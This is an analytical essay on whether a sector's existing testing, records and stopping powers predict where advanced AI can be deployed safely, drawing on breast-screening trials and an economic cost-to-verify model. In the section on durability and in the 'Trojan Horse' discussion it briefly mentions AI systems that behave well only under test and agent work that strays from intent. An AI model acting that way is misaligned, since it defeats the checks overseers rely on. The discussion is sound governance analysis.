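# Does a sector's existing testing and monitoring determine where advanced AI can be deployed safely?

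## The claim and the argument for it

Verification infrastructure means the standards, tests, records, reporting duties and stopping powers that a sector uses to find and correct errors. Medicine, aviation and banking built theirs long before they used AI. Several strands of recent writing on the economics and governance of AI point towards the claim that these older arrangements determine where organisations can deploy advanced AI safely. On this view, a sector that could already tell good work from bad will notice when an AI system goes wrong, while other sectors will find out late or not at all.

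Breast screening already had a way to check its readings before AI was introduced. If a woman is diagnosed with breast cancer after a normal mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) but before her next screening appointment, doctors call it an interval cancer, and reviewers compare the earlier mammogram with the one from the time of diagnosis. Of every 1,000 women screened in England, according to the official guidance *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, 992 get a normal result, and about 3 of those develop an interval cancer within three years. The same check works when software does part of the reading. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists, and counted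 the interval cancers that followed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is too small to prove that AI did better on this measure, but it shows that AI did no worse, within the 20% margin that the trial had set in advance.

A company that asks a chatbot whether to favour long-term or short-term growth has no answer key to check the advice against. Its results come in years later, mixed up with everything else that happened, and it never sees what the other choice would have brought. Researchers led from Esade Business School in Barcelona put choices of this kind to seven models across 15,000 simulations, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The models usually gave the same fashionable answer whatever the company's circumstances, a habit that Levina (2026), one of the researchers,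 calls "strategy trendslop" in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*. The researchers could measure this sameness, but they had no answer key either, so they could not mark an answer wrong. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, an economic model of AI deployment, class corporate strategy among the fields where checking costs too much, and call such work "dangerously easy to fake".

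### What verification infrastructure is

It has five parts.

- Reference standard: the agreed correct answer against which somebody scores an output. For a suspicious mammogram it is the biopsy result, for a speech recogniser a human transcript.
- Test procedure: an agreed way of trying a system out, so that two testers get comparable results. Random assignment and a margin fixed beforehand did this job in the Swedish trial.
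- Outcome record: a register of what happened later, which somebody keeps whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. Screening services match their own lists against cancer registries, and without that match most misses would stay hidden.
- Incident reporting: a duty or settled habit of telling others about a failure. If other screeners in England think the first readers should have seen a cancer, the case is a notifiable safety incident, and the service must investigate it and offer the woman an apology.
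- Power to stop: somebody's authority to suspend, restrict or withdraw a faulty system. Without it the other four parts produce knowledge and nothing else.

Infrastructure counts as existing if it predates the AI system in question and was not built for it. Norway's screening records are an example. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used them to score two successive versions of the same mammogram software, and they could be used to score a rival product just as well.

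The nearest official concept is "quality infrastructure". BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, and its partner organisations adopted a definition in June 2017 that lists metrology (the science of measurement), standardisation, accreditation, conformity assessment and, in regulated areas, market surveillance. The definition does not list outcome records separately, though they are what allows anyone to confirm or refute an AI output afterwards. "Verification infrastructure" also has a separate meaning in international relations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) uses it for the means of checking whether states keep to an agreement on AI.

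Regulation sets out what people must do. It often accompanies verification infrastructure, which lets people check whether the result was right, but either can exist without the other. A law can require suitable financial advice even when there is no agreed measure of suitability, and engineers can score speech recognisers against human transcripts without a law requiring it. The two sometimes overlap, as in "legal metrology", where the law governs measurement itself. The OECD's *Glossary* includes inspection and the legal control of measuring instruments in this category.

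AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a method of scoring, supply only the first two parts. None records what happened to the patient or the customer. Benchmarks also tend to test work that is easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI learns best, Jason Wei observes that almost all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have agreed right answers and can be checked quickly, at scale and with little noise, and that a benchmark without these properties would be unlikely to become popular.

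The definition also excludes tools made for one particular AI system. Suppose a bank makes its document-reading model cite a passage and state a confidence level for every answer. The answers are now easier to check, but these features don't count because the bank built them for the model. If purpose-built checks counted, the claim would be the truism that people can use AI safely wherever they have made it safe.

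### Failure and advanced AI

Failure means a harmful or serious error in real use. Where the data allow, it is best measured as a rate per unit of use, such as per scan, per mile or per transcript. Even in breast screening, that rate depends on a judgement about which cancers to count as failures. About 3 women in 1,000 develop an interval cancer, but in roughly 80% of these cases the earlier mammogram showed no sign of disease. In the rest, about 0.6 per 1,000, the first readers did not pick up the cancer, usually because the changes were hard to see without hindsight. According to the guidance, most screeners would have detected only 7 of every 100 interval cancers under review, or about 0.2 per 1,000 women. The same service could therefore report a failure rate of 3, 0.6 or 0.2 per 1,000, and a comparison with another sector could be wrong by a factor of fifteen even before AI is considered.

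Advanced AI means general systems, chiefly large language models and the agents that use them to pursue a goal over many steps. Catalini and colleagues describe agents that act "with broad agency rather than narrow instructions". The Swedish mammogram software, by contrast, does one job. Evidence from such narrow tools is relevant to advanced AI only if the existing checks that work for those tools also work for advanced AI.

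### What "determines" could mean

"Determine" could mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. Existing testing and monitoring might be necessary, so that no sector can deploy advanced AI safely without them. They might be sufficient, so that every sector that has them can deploy it safely. Or they might be the best single predictor of which sectors can use AI more safely than others.

The claim that existing testing and monitoring are necessary looks too strong. Many people use chatbots and image generators without any such infrastructure because, as Catalini and colleagues point out, a person can check the output in seconds. Their own rule is that people can safely automate a task "if and only if" the machine costs less than the worker and the checking costs less than the budget for it. But that rule concerns the cost of checking, which a new tool can lower as well as a long-established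 registry can. The claim that existing testing and monitoring are sufficient is also doubtful, since a sector may have excellent records that nobody acts on.

The predictor reading resembles a well-known claim about which work AI will automate. In *Verifiability*, an essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls verifiability "the new most predictive feature" of that work. He reasons that a model can practise a task repeatedly if an automatic process rewards each attempt, so models improve faster at mathematics and code than at strategic work. Wei proposes much the same rule. Neither rule is about safety, and a model can train well on a score that leaves out the errors people care about. Still, the predictor reading is the one worth testing, because a few exceptions do not refute it.

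Where organisations deploy AI is also a separate question from where they deploy it safely. Catalini and colleagues expect that a shortage of checking "does not stop deployment", because competition pushes firms to deploy without it. Some field evidence points the other way. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on 16 interviews in 12 companies. In four of them, staff could do more with AI in experiments than the company had put into production, and the study attributes the gap to a lack of means of verification. The sample is small and most interviewees already followed AI closely, so the study cannot establish what firms in general will do. Both patterns may well exist in different industries.

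Apparent success can be misleading in any case. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks typical of financial firms on four models, each in three set-ups. Of the 72 combinations, 57 got everything right in at least one demonstration, but only 32 met a production standard that also covered sustained accuracy, repeatability, traceable citations and informative confidence levels. The standard is one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, but a firm that judged by the demonstration would have approved 25 combinations that fell short of it, and the adoption figures would have included them all.

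### The argument in four premises

1. Fitness: a sector's existing checks catch the harmful errors that AI systems make there.
2. Correction: people act on what the checks catch, soon enough to prevent further harm.
3. Attribution: verification infrastructure, and not something that merely accompanies it, explains why AI is safer in some sectors than in others.
4. Durability: all this remains true as AI becomes more capable and more general.

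Conclusion: a sector's existing verification infrastructure is the best single predictor of whether organisations can deploy advanced AI safely there.

Fitness is false if the sector's tests have low validity, meaning that they miss the errors that matter in real use. The Norwegian records show how easily that could happen. The newer version of the software did better on cancers that screening had found, giving its highest risk score to 93.5% of them, compared with 87.1% for the older version. It did no better on interval cancers, which screening had not found, giving its highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A reference standard can also be wrong. Ahuja discovered a mistaken answer key partway through the study. Two models had been losing marks for correct answers, a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key, and every automated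 check had passed.

Correction fails if errors are recorded but the faulty system keeps running, or if the errors are discovered too late to help. The feedback delay, the time between an output and learning whether it was correct, can reach three years for a missed breast cancer. Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts such late discovery with chip-making, where manufacturers measure the wafer at each step and learn which step failed while they can still act. People can also disagree about what calls for action. English screening units classify interval cancers differently, so the same miss might lead to a formal investigation in one unit but not in another.

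Differences in safety could not be attributed to testing and monitoring if the sectors with good infrastructure just have easier tasks or richer organisations, or if the apparent differences arise because some sectors look harder for failures than others (detection bias). *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on the business use of AI agents, suggests a way to tell whether the nature of the work is the underlying cause. If checking is hard only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, it should get easier as the tools improve. If it stays hard, the obstacle is the work itself, and sectors such as breast screening have infrastructure because their work was already checkable.

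Durability would be false if new systems made errors the old checks weren't designed to find, produced more than the checkers could review, or behaved well only under test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper, argues that tests of a system's behaviour cannot support the assurances policymakers have begun to ask for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is less pessimistic. It holds that a test result should apply only to one defined service, not to a model or brand in general, and that one-off checks become outdated as systems change, but it accepts that compliance with existing sectoral rules is sometimes enough.

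The premises can fail separately. If only attribution fails, the old checks still protect patients, but they are little help to a planner predicting which sector comes next. If only durability fails, the argument may be right about today's mammogram software but wrong about agents.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no single author defends all of it. Catalini and colleagues supply much of the economics, but they want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good and build more of it. Taylor, who helped to set up the US government's AI safety effort, comes closer to the full argument, saying that verification works in mathematics, where anyone can check a machine-readable proof in minutes, but lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence. However, Taylor proposes new public tests to fix this.

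An older version of the idea concerns human experts. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that the worth of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert had a chance to learn its regularities. Klein later said in the McKinsey interview *Strategic decisions* that market entry, mergers and research investments do not really offer such an environment.

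### Rival answers

Some researchers would look first at the organisation's capabilities, including its absorptive capacity, the economists' term for the ability to take in and apply outside knowledge. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI systems in a large national school system, one that estimates children's body measurements from photographs and one that analyses their reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulty. Both worked well enough technically, but neither got past a limited pilot. For the first, data collection and early development took two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six more because staff had to negotiate approval and access at each site. Organisational capability and verification infrastructure partly overlap, though. Before wider use of the reading system, internal reviewers asked for validation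 against existing screening practice and for monitoring procedures, which are both verification infrastructure, as well as for referral pathways and consent rules, which are not.

Liability and regulation are the next possible explanations. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms pay for expert checking where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and that checking budgets collapse as liability approaches zero. If so, registries and audits may exist because someone in the sector has to pay for mistakes. But they also say that nobody can profitably take on a risk without a cheap way to verify the output, which partly answers this objection. Even people with a motive to check need something to check against, such as a biopsy result, and liability doesn't provide it.

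The last rival view is that capable AI will supply its own checks, so old infrastructure will stop mattering. Ahuja tested a simple form of this by having models re-read and correct their own answers. The share of output that a person still had to review fell from 49% to 44%, but the process took 2.3 times as long as a plain run. The error rate stayed within its 1% limit in 16 of 20 cases, against 17 of 20 without the second pass. That difference is small, but the second pass brought no detectable gain in accuracy. This fits Catalini and colleagues' argument that a model and a checker of similar design share blind spots, so their agreement proves little. The rival view is more plausible where the check does not rest on a model's opinion, as with a formal proof or the software tests that Wei describes, which somebody writes once and can then run against any solution. A normal mammogram cannot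 be checked this way, because part of the answer depends on what happens to the woman over the next three years.

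## How the cost of checking limits what can be deployed

Catalini and colleagues model the AI economy as a long list of tasks. For each task, they ask whether a machine can do it for less than a person would charge, and whether anybody can afford to check that the machine did it well. In their model, whether checking is affordable depends mostly on how long it takes for the result to become clear. A programmer learns within seconds whether a piece of code runs, while a missed breast cancer can take three years to come to light. If Catalini and colleagues are right, a sector's existing tests and records matter because they shorten this delay.

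### Two costs and four zones

The model gives every task a cost to automate:

*cost to automate = task entropy ÷ (compute × knowledge)*

Task entropy is how much someone would have to measure before the right answer became clear. It is low for copying figures from one form to another and high for business strategy. Knowledge is the sum of public information, such as scientific papers, and a firm's private information, such as its case files. Doubling either compute or knowledge halves the cost of automating a given task. Both keep growing, so that cost keeps falling.

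Every task also has a cost to verify:

*cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience*

The cost of checking rises with the time it takes to learn the result, even though nobody pays an expert to sit and wait three years for it. Catalini and colleagues reason that somebody has to answer for the output until then, and will want more money the longer that lasts. The formula divides by experience because an experienced expert can often tell early how a case will end. Compute is not in the formula, since faster chips make the work cheaper but do not make a bad loan default sooner.

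Under Catalini and colleagues' rule for safe automation, automating a task can cost no more than the worker's wage, and checking the result can cost no more than the verification budget, the most the firm is willing to spend on checking. These two limits divide all work into four zones. The last column of the table shows how the tasks in an invented economy of 100 tasks might be divided among them.

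| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30 |

Of these 100 tasks, machines can do 40 cheaply, and people can afford to check 50. The verifiable share is the 20% that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share machines can do minus the share people can check, which here is 40% minus 50%, or −10 percentage points.

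Catalini and colleagues call this gap the "central risk state of the economy", yet in the example it is negative while 20 tasks are in the runaway risk zone. They acknowledge this difficulty and say that the size of the zone drives the risk. They keep the gap as a gauge because the two should rise together whenever automation spreads faster than checking. However, their equation for alignment, meaning how closely AI systems keep to what people intended, counts only a positive gap. It would therefore show no pressure in this economy, even though half of the tasks that machines can do cheaply are too expensive to check.

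As compute grows without limit, every task becomes cheap to automate, and the two lower zones empty as the 30 artisan tasks move to the safe zone and the 30 tacit tasks move to the risk zone. The economy is then split evenly between the safe and risk zones, and only the cost of checking a task determines which zone it is in.

### Two tasks under one budget

Suppose a lender has two tasks, each of which a person can do in an hour for $100 and a machine can do for $2. The first is converting a loan file to a new format, and the second is judging whether an applicant will repay over three years. The lender will spend up to $50 to verify either one. Its expert checker also earns $100 an hour and has an experience level of 5, on a scale where a beginner has 1.

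If the file has an error, the lender's computer system rejects it within 15 minutes. The cost to verify is $100 × 0.25 ÷ 5, or $5, which is well inside the budget. It takes three years to find out whether the loan decision was right. That is 6,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year, so the cost to verify is $100 × 6,000 ÷ 5, or $120,000. The two tasks are equally cheap to automate, but the first is in the safe industrial zone and the second is deep in the runaway risk zone.

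This lender can afford to check decisions with a delay of up to 2.5 hours (the $50 budget times the experience of 5, divided by the $100 wage). To check the loan decision, it would have to raise the budget 2,400-fold, find an expert with 2,400 times the experience, or find a way to cut the delay. If the price of the machine's work fell from $2 to two cents, the lender would be more tempted to automate the loan decision but no better able to check it.

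The two limits are also flawed because they are applied separately. A task that cost $80 to automate and $40 to verify would meet both limits, even though the $120 total is more than the $100 it would cost to pay a person.

### What an old record changes

Now suppose the lender has kept its files on loans that ended years ago. It can run the machine on those applications with the outcomes hidden, then compare its judgements with what the borrowers did. If an expert can settle each comparison within an hour, the cost to verify falls to $20 and the task moves into the safe industrial zone.

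A lender with records of past loans can check an AI system against them without waiting for new borrowers to repay or default. In the model, this is the best reason to care whether a record existed before the AI system did. If a lender opens its first register today, it must wait three years for its first three-year results, however much it spends.

Catalini and colleagues say that incident registries and outcome archives make "claims and failures quickly adjudicable". They later divide the cost to verify by a factor that grows with the stock of such records. In their example, a payments company with years of disputed charges on file can classify a doubtful transaction faster than a newcomer can. They do not estimate the size of the factor.

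The arithmetic makes the register look better than it is, because a register tests the system and not the single decision. The lender learns how often the machine errs on old cases, but still has to wait three years to learn whether today's applicant will repay. An error rate may be enough for a lender with thousands of loans, but it is less reassuring to a patient. The formula allows only one delay per task, so it doesn't distinguish between learning the system's error rate and learning whether a particular decision was right.

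A more serious weakness is that the formula has no term for test validity. The lender's files, for example, cover only the applicants it accepted, so they cannot show how the machine would do with people the lender used to turn away. A quick test that misses the harmful errors lowers the cost to verify just as much as a good one, so the formula could place a dangerous task in the safe zone. Catalini and colleagues discuss this danger in their text. They report that Wu (2025) studied regulation that relies on a particular measure, such as a crash-test dummy, and found that organisations without strong internal alignment mostly worked towards the test rather than its broader purpose. Their formula leaves this out, so the model gives a reason why existing checks are inexpensive but only assumes that they are valid.

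New checks can also shorten the wait. In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent, after a certification that used simulated attacks to assess its risk. Catalini and colleagues present the case as an early example of a coming trend. It suggests that insurers will sometimes accept a purpose-built test where no old register exists, but it doesn't show that the agent rarely fails, because an insurer can also make a risk acceptable by charging more or covering less.

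### Why firms deploy what they cannot check

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI even when checking it is too expensive, partly because of competition and partly because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

Suppose the lender has no useful records and the machine's unchecked errors cause a $50,000 loss on one loan in every 100, or an average of $500 per loan. Automation saves $98 per loan, so a lender that bore the whole loss would be $402 worse off per loan and would keep its human staff. If it instead sold most of each loan to investors and bore only a tenth of the loss, its expected loss would be $50 per loan. It would then gain $48 on every loan it automated, while the investors would lose $450. In this example, the lender profits from unchecked automation whenever it bears less than about a fifth of the loss.

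In the model, a firm chooses its verification budget by weighing the cost of checks against the liability it expects from unchecked output. The budget rises when the firm is liable for more of the harm or runs more agents. It falls when the agents are better aligned, because each unchecked output is then less dangerous.

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm the "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction). Its size is:

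*misaligned fraction × unverified fraction × volume of agent work*

Suppose there are 1,000 units of work, a tenth of the work strays from what people intended, and half goes unverified. The harm is then 50 units. If the volume doubles while the checkers can still handle only 500 units, the unverified fraction rises to three quarters and the harm triples to 150. Harm grows faster than the work because the extra output adds to the volume and also lowers the fraction that is checked.

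Even with better motives, each firm would have a reason to wait for the others to check first. A firm that checks carefully pays the full cost itself, but the precedents, tools and safety knowledge it produces also help its competitors.

The evidence for this is mostly historical analogy. Catalini and colleagues cite the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash, and thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term effects. According to Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini also cites the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading made US share prices collapse within minutes. That example fits the formula badly. Traders saw the crash almost at once, so the feedback delay was tiny and the cost to verify should have been low, but the damage came faster than anyone could respond. The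 formula includes how long people take to learn of an error but leaves out whether they still have time to act on it.

More recent evidence comes from software. Catalini and colleagues cite Google's DORA reports, which found that greater use of AI went with less stable software delivery, even as people felt more productive. This is only an association, and other changes at the same firms could explain it. But software has plenty of fast tests, so the model would predict the least trouble there.

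The liability term may also explain why the companies interviewed for *Agentic AI in Industry* limited their use of AI. An industrial company that would suffer from its own breakdowns has a strong reason to wait. Firms whose mistakes mainly harm others are more worrying because they have less reason to hold back. On this account, testing and monitoring affect whether errors are found, while liability has more influence on whether a firm deploys AI at all.

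### Late automation in regulated industries

Catalini and colleagues predict that regulated industries will be the last to hand over whole jobs to AI. In finance and healthcare, an error can be a reportable event that puts a firm's licence at risk, so regulation in effect sets a minimum share of output that the firm must be able to verify. They expect firms in these industries to use AI first for drafting, triage and decision support. Firms in lightly regulated markets, in their account, will release products with less checking and compete on speed, until lawsuits or a ruined reputation force them to add checks.

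The second half of the prediction is that once a regulator has approved a checking system, the industry will keep it. Any replacement would need approval too, and a newcomer lacks both the capital to cover liabilities and decades of "failure knowledge", in the paper's term. An old bank or hospital group could therefore offer guarantees that a new AI company could not.

If this is right, a count of AI deployments at any one date would be misleading, because the sectors with the best checks would seem to lag behind those with the worst. The Swedish mammogram trial fits the prediction that sectors with the best checks would seem behind, since it involved software with one narrow job. But it is a single case, and nobody could refute the prediction because it includes no dates or thresholds.

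The prediction implies that old checks will survive, but not that they will keep working. Firms keep an approved check for commercial reasons, which would apply equally if the check had stopped catching the errors that matter. A firm whose advantage rests on its approved system has a motive to defend it when the technology changes.

### Weak points in the model

Catalini and colleagues have not fitted the model to deployment data. They give no values for task entropy, experience or the verification budget in any real sector, so the model cannot yet be used to place an actual task on either side of the line. They only sketch the extensions, including the argument that markets spend too little on checking, and leave the full formal treatment for a later version. In June 2026, the MIT Sloan press release *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) still described the work as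 a working paper.

In *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark found the paper full of fun ideas but asked whether it was "theory slop". Parts of it read to Clark like AI-generated text, especially the economic theory, which seemed to be there more for show than for support. Clark adds that there is no real way to know. The paper's opening note acknowledges help with the manuscript from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

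Who or what drafted the algebra doesn't affect whether it is correct, and most of it is simple enough to check by hand. The main propositions hold, but largely because they follow from the definitions. If "verifiable" means "costs less than the budget to verify", a bigger budget must make more tasks verifiable. One derivation, in the footnote on free-riding, looks wrong. It assumes infinitely many firms, each too small to affect the total amount of checking, but its equation has each firm act as if its own effort changed the total. Correcting this would make the firms check even less, so the conclusion still holds.

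The model's treatment of expertise is a bigger problem, because experience can either lower or raise the cost of checking. In the basic formula, more experience makes checking cheaper. But Catalini and colleagues also allow for experts' wages rising faster than their experience. If wages grow with experience to the power 1.5, doubling an expert's experience makes checking about 41% more expensive. Which effect applies depends on how fast wages rise with experience, which the paper does not estimate and which could differ between radiologists and software engineers.

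Once a check is codified, as with a software test that runs automatically, it counts in the model as execution, meaning ordinary work that a machine can do. Verification covers only what the codified checks leave out, chiefly unusual cases that nobody foresaw. Much of what a sector means by testing would therefore count as execution. Yet according to the same paper, registries and archives lower the cost to verify. The two passages are compatible if a record can help both the machine and its checker, but then the same record makes a task both safer and cheaper to automate, so a sector with good records will attract more AI as well as catch more of its errors.

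Catalini and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing two kinds of proprietary data. Machines learn what to produce from finished work, such as signed contracts and completed code. Records of rejection, such as a reviewer's corrections, near-misses and the reasons an engineer blocked a release, help people decide what to refuse. The distinction is useful for judging a sector's infrastructure. For example, a hospital with millions of old scans but no record of which readings were wrong has plenty of data for training a model but little for checking it.

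The last weak point is the assumption that checking depends on human time. MIT Sloan's press release describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology", but the paper says that better monitoring tools can shorten the delay and that simulated practice can build up experience. The paper's objection to AI checkers is that they share blind spots, which its equations represent as a penalty whose size is assumed rather than measured. Existing infrastructure is also among the forms of checking that depend least on human time. For example, once a cancer registry exists, a computer can match it against a screening list overnight.

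The case for human limits is strongest on volume, which the formula leaves out. The lender's expert can check a converted file in three minutes, at a cost of $5. If the machine converts 10,000 files a day, the checks take 500 hours, or the full working day of about 63 experts. The lender cannot do them all, even though each one is affordable. Catalini and colleagues accept that firms will have to check samples, but in their equations verifying the ten-thousandth file costs the same as verifying the first.

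### Who checks, and who pays for the standards

In the model, one expert checks an output after the machine has produced it. Economists had already studied who should do the checking and when. *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (Barzel, 1982) begins with the example of buying an orange. An orange is easy to weigh, but the buyer wants juice and can't see the pulp through the skin. A buyer who wants only the best quarter of the oranges in a bin has to inspect about four for each one bought, and the next buyer inspects many of the same oranges again. If the grocer sorts them beforehand, each orange is measured only once. Where the grocer can measure as easily as the customers, competition will push the grocer to do it.

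By the same reasoning, an AI vendor that tested its product once could spare a thousand customers from repeating the test, but they would have to trust the vendor. Barzel notes that a shopper buying six bottles of beer touches one or two to see whether they are cold, so a seller can save money by cooling only the bottles that are easiest to reach. Similarly, a rope maker who knows that customers test the exposed end can strengthen only that end. In both cases the customer's test is quick and easy but gives the wrong result, a possibility that the formula for the cost to verify leaves out.

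Barzel explains warranties by noting that it is sometimes cheapest to let the buyer find the faults in use. Driving a new car reveals its defects at little extra cost, and the maker can check the owner's complaint fairly easily. Sellers seldom guarantee used cars, because it is hard to tell whether the seller or the buyer caused the fault. Murray reports Catalini's proposal that AI companies sell "liability as a service", which is in effect a warranty on an agent's work. Such a warranty would suit errors that show up in use and that money can put right, but not a missed cancer, which meets neither condition.

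Barzel (2005), in *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, argues that a contractual guarantee shifts enforcement to the state but requires objective, verifiable measurements. A client who cannot show that strategic advice was wrong cannot claim on a guarantee that it would be right. Catalini and colleagues likewise say that insurers first need standard incident reports and auditable records. Where a sector has no agreed measure of error, checking is expensive and liability is weak, so the firm has less ability and less reason to check.

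If buyers cannot judge the product, they can watch how the seller makes it. Barzel gives the example of airlines that sent their own engineers to inspect aircraft while Boeing was building them. When an AI agent's result will take years to judge, the equivalent would be to inspect the data, the tools and the log of the agent's steps. This can catch careless work, but a careful process can still produce a bad forecast. Barzel says the 1982 article contains only casual observations and no serious tests, so these ideas about how markets cope are hypotheses, not findings.

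Gregory Tassey, an economist at NIST, the US standards institute, calls measurement and test methods "infratechnologies" because they serve as infrastructure for a whole industry. In *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure* (2008), he argues that research, production control and sales between firms all depend on accurate measurement. If a buyer and a seller use the same acceptance test (the test a product must pass before the buyer takes it), they argue less and new products spread faster.

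A shared test is worth most when everybody can use it, but a firm cannot easily charge for something everybody can use. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, concludes that firms spend too little on such methods. The main example is biotechnology, where only 12 of the 50 largest companies were profitable some 25 years after Genentech became the first biotech company to go public. Tassey attributes this partly to companies that moved from basic science to particular drugs without first developing the general technologies and research tools in between. Drug development is slow and risky for other reasons too, so the figure is weak evidence for that explanation. Tassey also worked for an institute whose purpose is to supply shared testing methods.

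Catalini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI and add that records of failure tend towards monopoly, because the firm with the most cases has the most useful records. If each firm keeps its records private, others will repeat errors that somebody has already discovered. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund outcome registries in each sector and to make firms record incidents in compatible formats. Yet in the same paper they advise companies to build private failure records as a defence against competitors. Both pieces of advice make sense for the people receiving them, but a firm that follows its own interest will not build the shared register.

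Testing and monitoring infrastructure is slow to build and hard to buy, so sectors that already have it have solved a problem that a single AI company cannot solve by spending more. This supports the idea that existing infrastructure is a good predictor of safe use. But Barzel (2004), in *Standards and the Form of Agreement*, predicts that an attribute is more likely to be standardized the cheaper it is to measure and the more widely people can use the measurement. That fits the rival explanation that these sectors had more checkable work to begin with.

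## Absorptive capacity and general-purpose technologies

The formula for the cost to verify treats expertise as something a firm can hire by the hour. Economists who study how firms adopt new technology doubt that a firm can buy all the expertise it needs. They think a firm's gains from a technology depend on what its people already know and on how much else it is willing to change. If the same applies to checking AI, a sector's tests and registries are much less useful without the people and routines that developed around them.

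### Why learning depends on earlier learning

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argue that this ability depends largely on the related knowledge the firm already has.

Their argument starts with individual memory. People remember new things by linking them to what they know, so someone who knows a subject well learns new things about it more easily. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood the concepts behind the commands. But if people stop practising before they can reliably solve one kind of problem, little of the skill carries over to the next.

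A firm's absorptive capacity depends on whether its employees can understand one another as well as on what each of them knows. Somebody has to notice outside information, and colleagues have to know enough to follow that person's explanation. A hospital with one AI specialist whom nobody else understands would have little absorptive capacity, however good the specialist. A common language helps, but if everyone has the same training, the staff may overlook or reject ideas from outside.

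Absorptive capacity builds on itself, because what a firm learns this year makes it easier to learn more next year and to judge which new developments are worth pursuing. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may therefore never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". It no longer knows enough to see what it is missing, and catching up would be expensive even if it did. For example, several firms left the calculator industry when it switched from electromechanical to electronic parts.

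On this account, a screening service that has compared its readings with later cancers for decades is better prepared to judge AI than a consultancy that has never tracked how its advice turned out. The consultancy may not even recognize that such tracking would be useful.

### How Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal inferred it from spending on research and development. A firm's own research produces new products and keeps its staff able to understand other people's research. If firms value this second benefit, they should spend more on research where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb.

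They tested this on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which research managers rated the relevance of different sciences on a seven-point scale. They assumed that firms find basic science harder to absorb than applied science, because basic scientists do not aim their work at a firm's needs. In one of their estimates, research spending as a share of sales was about 0.19 percentage points higher for each extra point of relevance given to a basic science, and about 0.08 points lower for each extra point given to an applied science. Computer science behaved more like a basic science, which they attributed to how fast the field was changing.

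The results fit the theory, but the test is indirect. Firms spend as if they valued the ability to learn, but this does not show that firms with more of this ability got more out of a new technology, let alone that they made fewer mistakes with it.

Despite the worry about free-riding, firms in chemicals and electrical equipment spent more on research where more of their rivals' findings leaked out, although this result was not quite statistically significant under one of the methods. Cohen and Levinthal's explanation is that a firm needs its own research to make use of the leaks. The same might apply to a public register of AI failures. Anyone could read it for free, but only firms with relevant expertise would learn much from it, so a government that paid for the register might have to pay for training too.

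### What a testing tool can carry

Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation to spread faster when its makers have built it fully into equipment, because users then need less expertise. Some parts of verification infrastructure come close to being built in this way. A hospital can adopt a reference standard, a scoring program or a set of old scans with known outcomes without creating them itself.

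Staff judgement is harder to transfer. Staff must decide whether the old scans resemble those of the hospital's own patients, what error rate is too high, and whether a strange result comes from a fault in the software or, as Ahuja found, in the labels used to test it.

Routines are even harder to acquire, because they include knowing who should receive a warning, who will act on it and whom to call when the usual person is away. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm cannot buy this kind of knowledge and put it to use quickly. New staff and consultants bring general expertise, but they learn a firm's procedures, needs and outside contacts only by working there. The same limit applies to stopping powers, because copying another country's law on withdrawing faulty devices does not give a government the inspectors' sense of when to use it.

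Existing infrastructure therefore comes with people who have used it for years. If an old registry catches more AI errors than a new one, the reason could be its records or its staff, and comparing registries alone would not show which.

### When machines learn too

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that only people learn. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, asks what changes when software also learns. The study draws on a review of earlier research and 40 interviews at eight small and medium-sized Italian firms that put AI at the centre of their business.

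People learn best when a subject is close to what they already know, but a model may find statistical patterns in any data it receives, including data from areas the staff know little about. Pedota therefore counts a firm's accumulated data, or "data heritage", as part of its prior knowledge, and separates the effort of gathering data from the older effort of searching for knowledge. Each makes the other more productive, because a firm with more data can better judge which data to collect next. Old outcome records are therefore useful for more than checking. This also suggests that a company rich in data could enter a new field faster than Cohen and Levinthal would expect.

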